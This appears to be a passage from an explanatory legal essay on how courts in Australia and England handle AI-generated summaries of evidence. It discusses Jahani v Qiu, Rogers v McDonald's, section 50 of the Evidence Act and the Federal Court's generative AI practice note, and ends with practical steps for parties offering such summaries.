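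Suppose McNall had instead refused the whole request because "nothing suggests that HMRC's search was inadequate", and his AI summary had omitted the eight missing documents. The taxpayers could have pointed to the page of their submissions that mentioned them. If HMRC had accepted that the documents were not on its list, all four conditions would probably have been met. The taxpayers could also have argued, more simply, that the judge had failed to consider an important point. They would not have needed to know that he had used AI to make either argument. The Upper Tribunal could then have set the decision aside and either sent the case back or made a new decision.

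An error in an AI summary is far harder to challenge if it influences the judge without appearing in the reasons. For example, if a summary makes a witness seem evasive and the judge writes only that she was "unconvincing", the reasons contain no false statement to point to. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), the Court of Appeal confirmed that an appeal court must assume the trial judge took all the evidence into account, unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. If a judge admitted relying on an AI summary in place of the transcript, that might be such a reason. The parties therefore have a strong interest in disclosure, which a judge who has cut corners has a strong reason to avoid.

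A judgment would not automatically be invalid because the judge copied an AI summary into it. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a judge had taken about 94% of the words of his judgment from one side's closing submissions. The Court of Appeal thought this thoroughly bad practice but dismissed the appeal, because it was satisfied that he had considered the other side's case. McNall quotes a similar test from a 2025 Upper Tribunal decision, *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, that a fair reading must make it clear that the judge brought "their own independent judgment" to the issues. A decision could pass that test and still contain a factual error from a summary, so a party who finds one does better to challenge the error than the use of AI.

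## What happens when a party gives the court an AI summary?

A party that gives a court an AI summary is responsible for the summary's accuracy and must let the other side check it against the source documents. In *Jahani v Qiu*, an Australian insolvency case, the plaintiffs used AI to summarise more than 7,500 documents a few weeks before trial. The judge saw nothing wrong with using AI this way, but the trial was still delayed by four months and the plaintiffs had to pay the defendants' wasted costs.

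### The Federal Court of Australia's practice note

The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), which Chief Justice Debra Mortimer issued on 16 April, applies to everyone who appears before the court or files documents with it. That includes litigants without lawyers, witnesses, and people outside the case who must produce documents under a subpoena. The court welcomes generative AI as a way to make litigation cheaper and faster, but lists uses that call for caution.

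Some court documents must name the party or lawyer who prepared them, and if that person used AI, the court expects them to have checked the result. For a summary of evidence, this mainly means confirming that the evidence exists, that the court could reasonably make the proposed findings, and that any chronology is accurate. The court warns that a tool may confirm that information is accurate "even when it is not", so asking a chatbot to check its own summary is a poor way to meet this duty.

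The list does not include completeness, so a chronology that omits a letter helpful to the other side could satisfy it. A lawyer who deliberately left the letter out would probably breach the general duty not to mislead the court.

There is no general duty to disclose AI use. However, a party must disclose it when AI has summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on for a statement of fact or an opinion, when AI has created images or recordings for the court, or when its use might affect whether evidence is admissible or how the court treats it. For example, if an accountant relies on an AI summary of a company's ledgers for her opinion on when the company became insolvent, she must disclose this at the start of her report and briefly explain where and how she used AI. A barrister who uses AI to draft a chronology for his argument need not disclose this unprompted, but he must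 be ready to tell the court, if asked, which tool he used, how and for what purpose.

Unlike the English advice to judges, the court's rules on confidential material cover secured tools as well as public ones. When a party in Australia has to hand over material, its opponent has an implied obligation to use it only for that case, much like the English rule on disclosed documents. If a law firm uses a closed tool to extract a table of a bank's loan terms and then reuses the table for another client, the firm may breach that obligation even though nothing has leaked. The court concedes in a footnote that being certain about such limits may be "inconvenient or even quite difficult", and that this difficulty may influence whether to use the tool at all.

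Breaching the practice note can lead to costs orders and questions about professional obligations. The court can also refuse a document. In *Barron v BT Funds Management*, an insurance dispute, the judge called a proposed pleading "AI slop" and refused permission to file it, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court denies leave to file pleading called ‘AI slop’*. Another court dismissed a delivery driver's claim after inferring that the documents in the AI-generated list of evidence he relied on did not exist, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*.

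Judges were already ordering parties' lawyers to pay for AI errors before the practice note existed. In a native title case, about Indigenous people's rights to land, the applicant filed a summary document with footnotes to historical and anthropological reports. One respondent, who had to produce those reports, spent considerable time looking for them before concluding that most did not exist or were fabricated, according to Mondaq's *Australian Federal Court orders costs against law firm*. Murphy (2025), in *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group*, ordered the applicant's solicitors to pay the resulting costs themselves.

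### How a summary can prove thousands of documents

A party normally proves the contents of a document by putting the document or a copy into evidence, which is slow and expensive when there are thousands of contracts. Section 50 of Australia's Evidence Act 1995 allows the court to accept a summary of two or more documents instead, if they are too voluminous or complex to examine conveniently. The party must first serve the summary on every other party, with the name and address of the person who prepared it, and give those parties a reasonable opportunity to examine or copy the documents.

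A section 50 summary is itself evidence, whereas a chronology attached to a barrister's argument helps the judge find the evidence. The judge may never see the contracts behind the summary, so a judge's duty to read the underlying documents gives little protection, and the opponent's check matters much more.

*Royal Express Pty Ltd (Receivers and Managers Appointed) (Administrator Appointed) v Huang* (McEvoy, 2023) sets out how the section works, although the case did not involve AI. McEvoy allowed tables of bank transfers and invoices drawn from more than 5,000 pages of financial records. Following earlier cases, he asked whether the tables summarised information in the documents or stated conclusions about them, whether the documents were too voluminous or complex to examine conveniently, and whether the other parties had a reasonable opportunity to examine or copy them.

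The party may limit the summary to particular facts, such as the date and amount of each transfer, and need not describe every document. Choosing those facts involves judgment, so the section exempts the summary from the rule that generally keeps opinions out of evidence. Access to the documents lets the opponent object if the selection is unfair, but judges read the access requirement fairly narrowly. McEvoy noted an earlier judge's ruling that it covers the chance to copy or examine the documents, but not time to analyse them in detail.

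AI fits some of these requirements awkwardly. The section requires the name and address of a person. The best candidate is probably the solicitor who ran the tool and corrected its output, since she can explain what she did and the other side can question her method. The line between information and conclusions also limits what she should ask the tool for. Suppose a contract for a flat includes a deposit of $80,000 and a clause on when the developer may use it. The amount is information, but whether the developer could use the deposit in June is a conclusion about what the clause means. In a table, a "yes" under "Release permitted" would look just as factual as the amount beside it.

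### Jahani v Qiu, step by step

The case concerns Ralan, a group involved in more than 30 property developments. The plaintiffs allege that the group released and used buyers' deposits, and that more than $288 million of these deposits were outstanding when it went into administration. They rely on the law of voidable transactions, which lets a court undo certain deals a company made before it failed, and on the liability of people involved in someone else's wrongdoing.

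*Federal Court rules on cost impacts of AI use* (Carolino, 2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs served proposed summaries of more than 7,500 documents on 11 August, before a trial due to start on 28 September 2026. They had used generative AI to extract information from the documents, and their solicitors had then reviewed and corrected the results by hand.

Three days later the plaintiffs served an updated version, this time with the underlying documents. The defendants checked a sample and found errors. The plaintiffs accepted that these were errors but disputed that they mattered.

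A misspelt street name in one row of such a summary is harmless, but a wrong date could affect whether a court can undo a transaction. Australian law generally allows this only if the transaction took place within a set period before the company's insolvency process began, and the length of that period depends on the kind of transaction. If the tool copied the date a contract was printed instead of the date the parties signed it, the deal could wrongly appear to fall inside or outside the period. Even harmless errors found in a spot check give the other side a reason to worry about the rows it did not check.

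The plaintiffs then asked the court for permission under section 50 to prove about 7,627 documents through the summaries. At the hearing on 22 September, six days before the trial, both sides agreed that the section would help them avoid putting thousands of documents into evidence. The defendants objected to the timing. They argued that they had not had enough time or access to the source documents to verify the summaries while preparing for trial, and the plaintiffs had kept revising the summaries.

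The court adjourned the section 50 application, gave the parties a new timetable for narrowing their differences, and moved the start of the trial to 1 February 2027. It did not decide on that occasion whether the summaries met the section's conditions. *Jahani* is therefore good authority on how parties should handle an AI summary, but it does not settle whether one can prove the contents of 7,627 documents.

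A rough calculation supports the defendants. If checking one document against its row takes two minutes, which is quick for a contract, checking 7,627 documents takes about 254 hours. There were 30 working days between 14 August and the trial, so one person would have had to spend eight and a half hours on this every working day. Each revised version would have added work, unless the plaintiffs marked every change.

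### Why the plaintiffs paid, though the AI use was proper

The defendants had found inaccuracies and sought costs, relying partly on the practice note, which describes presenting inaccurate information to the court as unacceptable and warns of costs orders. Justice Cheeseman did not accept that the note gave them a separate ground. According to Carolino, she explained that the court had not meant to discourage responsible use of AI on large bodies of documents, where the party adequately discloses the use and verifies the results. She saw no "vice" in using it responsibly for a mechanical task of this size.

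The court already had a general power to order costs before April 2026, as the native title case shows, and the note's warning that costs may follow does not create another. If it did, a party whose paralegals made ten errors in a table would be safer from a costs order than a party whose AI tool made the same ten errors and whose solicitors disclosed how they produced the table. Lawyers would then have a reason to conceal their use of AI.

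The judge ordered the plaintiffs to pay the defendants' "costs thrown away", meaning money wasted because the September hearing was postponed, such as fees for barristers who had reserved those weeks. She did so because of how the plaintiffs had run the section 50 exercise, particularly their late disclosure of how much it was growing. She would very likely have made the same order if a team of clerks had produced the same summaries on the same dates.

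The defendants' position still has some merit, because AI cuts the cost of summarising 7,500 documents far more than the cost of checking the summary. Without AI, the plaintiffs would have needed many people to summarise so many documents, which would have forced them to start much earlier or choose fewer documents. A court that treats AI as just another way to do mechanical work could miss this change in incentives. Justice Cheeseman's approach deals with it indirectly, by making a party that produces too much too late pay for the delay.

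She also advised that if the plaintiffs may use AI to extract information, there was "no principled reason" why the defendants should not use equivalent technology to speed up their own review. Her example was a preliminary sorting of contracts by type, which the defendants would then verify against the sources. The advice is sound for that purpose. Having one AI tool approve another's summary would be riskier, since models have been much worse at noticing omissions than invented details, and both tools may misread the same bad scan.

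### Rogers v McDonald's: agreeing the method first

Justice Cheeseman cited *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)* (Lee, 2026), a decision that another judge of the court had published a month earlier. The case is a class action over unpaid work that managers at McDonald's restaurants say they did before and after their rostered shifts. The trial will begin in early 2028 and last ten weeks. Information about who worked when is scattered across many kinds of business records in different places, and the parties need it in usable form before they can even negotiate.

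The judge had heard that earlier cases spent "vast" sums on collating records of this sort. On 25 August 2026 he ordered the parties to confer, with the help of a technology expert, on whether AI could do some of the work. They had to consider using it to analyse data on the size of the claims, prepare chronologies and summaries of primary documents, and manage documents generally. They had until 6 November to confer, and also had to give the court a report or a draft protocol. He left the choice of technology and supplier open and expected that existing commercial models would probably be good enough.

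He set conditions for whatever they chose. The process must:

- preserve traceability to the primary records, so that the source of any output remains ascertainable;
- let people test and correct the output, "to some level";
- protect privileged and confidential material where necessary;
- remain under appropriate human supervision.

Traceability is the most useful of these for an opponent. If a table shows that a manager clocked in at 5.52 for a 6.00 shift on 40 occasions, and each entry links to its time record, McDonald's lawyers can open any of the 40 in seconds and see whether the tool misread 5.52 for 5.59. Without the links, they would have to find each record themselves, and would probably end up rebuilding the table. The time needed to check a summary depends on traceability at least as much as on the number of errors.

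"To some level" is vague. Lee did not specify an acceptable error rate or who must do the testing, and left those details to the protocol. That is reasonable for a judge who says he lacks technical expertise, but it leaves later courts with a list of qualities from *Rogers* and no standard for measuring them. The decision also concerns preparation for a mediation and a distant trial, and does not settle whether the resulting summaries will count as evidence.

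Clifford Chance's *Australia's Federal Court puts AI to the test* (2026) discusses *Rogers* and another decision of the same court, made a day apart, and suggests that they could mark a new phase in which judges explore AI as a tool for managing complex cases. Before then, courts had mostly been concerned with stopping lawyers from misusing it.

The plaintiffs in *Jahani* served their first summaries two weeks before Lee's order, so they could not have copied his approach. The parties in *Rogers* discuss the method more than a year before trial, when a disagreement takes a few meetings to resolve, whereas the defendants in *Jahani* saw the product seven weeks before trial, and the parties lost their trial date because of the disagreement.

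### New South Wales and England compared

The Supreme Court of New South Wales might not have allowed the *Jahani* exercise. Its practice note for parties, SC Gen 23, lets them summarise documents with AI but bans AI-generated witness statements, affidavits and other material that a party puts into evidence. On that wording, parties can use an AI summary as a working aid but not as evidence. A party can ask for permission to use AI for an exhibit to an affidavit only in exceptional cases, and it must identify the program and explain the proposed use.

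The state has its own Evidence Act with the same section 50, and insolvency claims of this kind can go to either court. Two courts in the same city may therefore treat the same table differently.

In autumn 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses and experts giving evidence in civil cases in England and Wales declare any use of AI. For documents such as written arguments, the council had favoured in its interim report relying on the professional responsibility of the lawyer named on them, without a separate declaration.

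| Document | Federal Court of Australia | Supreme Court of New South Wales | Civil Justice Council, England and Wales (proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology or summary to support argument | Allowed; responsible person confirms accuracy | Allowed | Named lawyer takes responsibility |
| Written submissions | Responsible person confirms that authorities and evidence exist | Author verifies this in the document, and not by AI alone | Named lawyer takes responsibility |
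| Summary offered as evidence | Possible under section 50; disclosure if a witness relies on it | Barred on the wording, with permission possible for some exhibits | Declaration if it is part of a witness's evidence |
| Witness statement | Must reflect the witness's own knowledge; some uses need disclosure | AI may not generate the content, and the statement must confirm that it did not | Declaration of any use |
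| Expert report | Must contain the expert's own opinion; some uses need disclosure | AI drafting needs the court's permission | Declaration of any use |

All of these bodies are stricter about witness evidence than about argument, and for good reason. If AI changes a witness's "I think he was angry" to "he was angry", nobody can check the change against a document, because the source is the witness's memory. Anyone with access to a set of contracts can check a table summarising them. A rule that treats the two alike, as the New South Wales ban does on its face, prevents useful summaries to guard against a danger that mostly affects testimony.

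One advantage of the New South Wales approach is that a party asking for permission has to describe its tool and method to the court and the opponent before doing the work. Lee ordered much the same early conversation in *Rogers*. A declaration of the kind the Civil Justice Council recommends comes later, when the evidence is finished. An opponent who read it would know to look harder at a schedule attached to a witness statement, but would have no extra time to do so.

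### Who pays for the checking?

The party that offers the summary pays for the first check, since its named lawyer has to take responsibility for the document. The opponent then pays for its own check. In *Jahani* the order for costs thrown away covered the costs wasted when the hearing was postponed, not the 254 hours or so of comparing rows with contracts. At an assumed $300 an hour, that comparison would cost about $76,000. The defendants would normally recover part of it only if they won the case, because in Australia, as in England, the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs at the end.

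That is tolerable between two well-funded companies but harsh on an individual with no lawyer, who cannot check thousands of rows and has no secured AI tool to help. A judge can limit the summary to the documents that matter, or allow it only if the party that wants to use it pays for an independent check. Neither *Jahani* nor the practice note expressly provides for this, but the Federal Court's general power to give directions is wide enough to allow it.

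Sampling can reduce both sides' costs. Suppose they agree to check 300 of 7,627 rows, chosen at random, and find six with a wrong date or amount. That is 2%, which suggests about 150 bad rows in the whole table, and the party that made it should correct it before the opponent spends any more. If they find none, the true error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to 76 bad rows. The parties could then check in full only the transactions where an error would change the result, such as those close to a time limit. Sampling rows does not reveal documents the tool skipped, so somebody also has to compare the list of documents with the table.

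### How much notice and access does an opponent need?

Section 50 does not specify a number of days, and the cases suggest that specifying one would not help much. In *Royal Express*, the judge gave permission 48 days after the plaintiff sent notice of its tables. In *Jahani*, the first summaries also came 48 days before the planned start of the trial.

The cases differed in almost every other way. The *Royal Express* defendants had access to the documents throughout, and only one of them objected. The plaintiff left the disputed tables out of its application, and the court had set a later date, in April 2024, to deal with objections to evidence. In *Jahani* the tables kept changing, the defendants had already found errors, and the 48 days ended in a trial.

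Taken with the practice note and *Rogers*, those two cases suggest what a party should provide if it wants its summary to survive:

1. **The source documents on the same day as the summary.** Each row should link to its document and page. Three days passed in *Jahani* between the first summaries and the documents, and for those three days nobody on the other side could check anything.
2. **An account of the method.** The Federal Court already expects parties to be able to name the tool, its purpose and how they used it. The instruction given to the tool matters too, because a request for "all deposits released before 2018" explains why later ones are missing.
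3. **A fixed version.** If corrections are unavoidable, the party should mark each one, so that the opponent rechecks 40 rows and not 7,627.
4. **An early warning of scale.** This was the main failing in *Jahani*. A party that expects to summarise thousands of documents can tell the other side how many before it has finished, or even before it has started.
5. **A date for objections well before the trial.** The opponent needs time to find errors, and the party that made the summary needs time to correct them or to put the disputed documents themselves into evidence.
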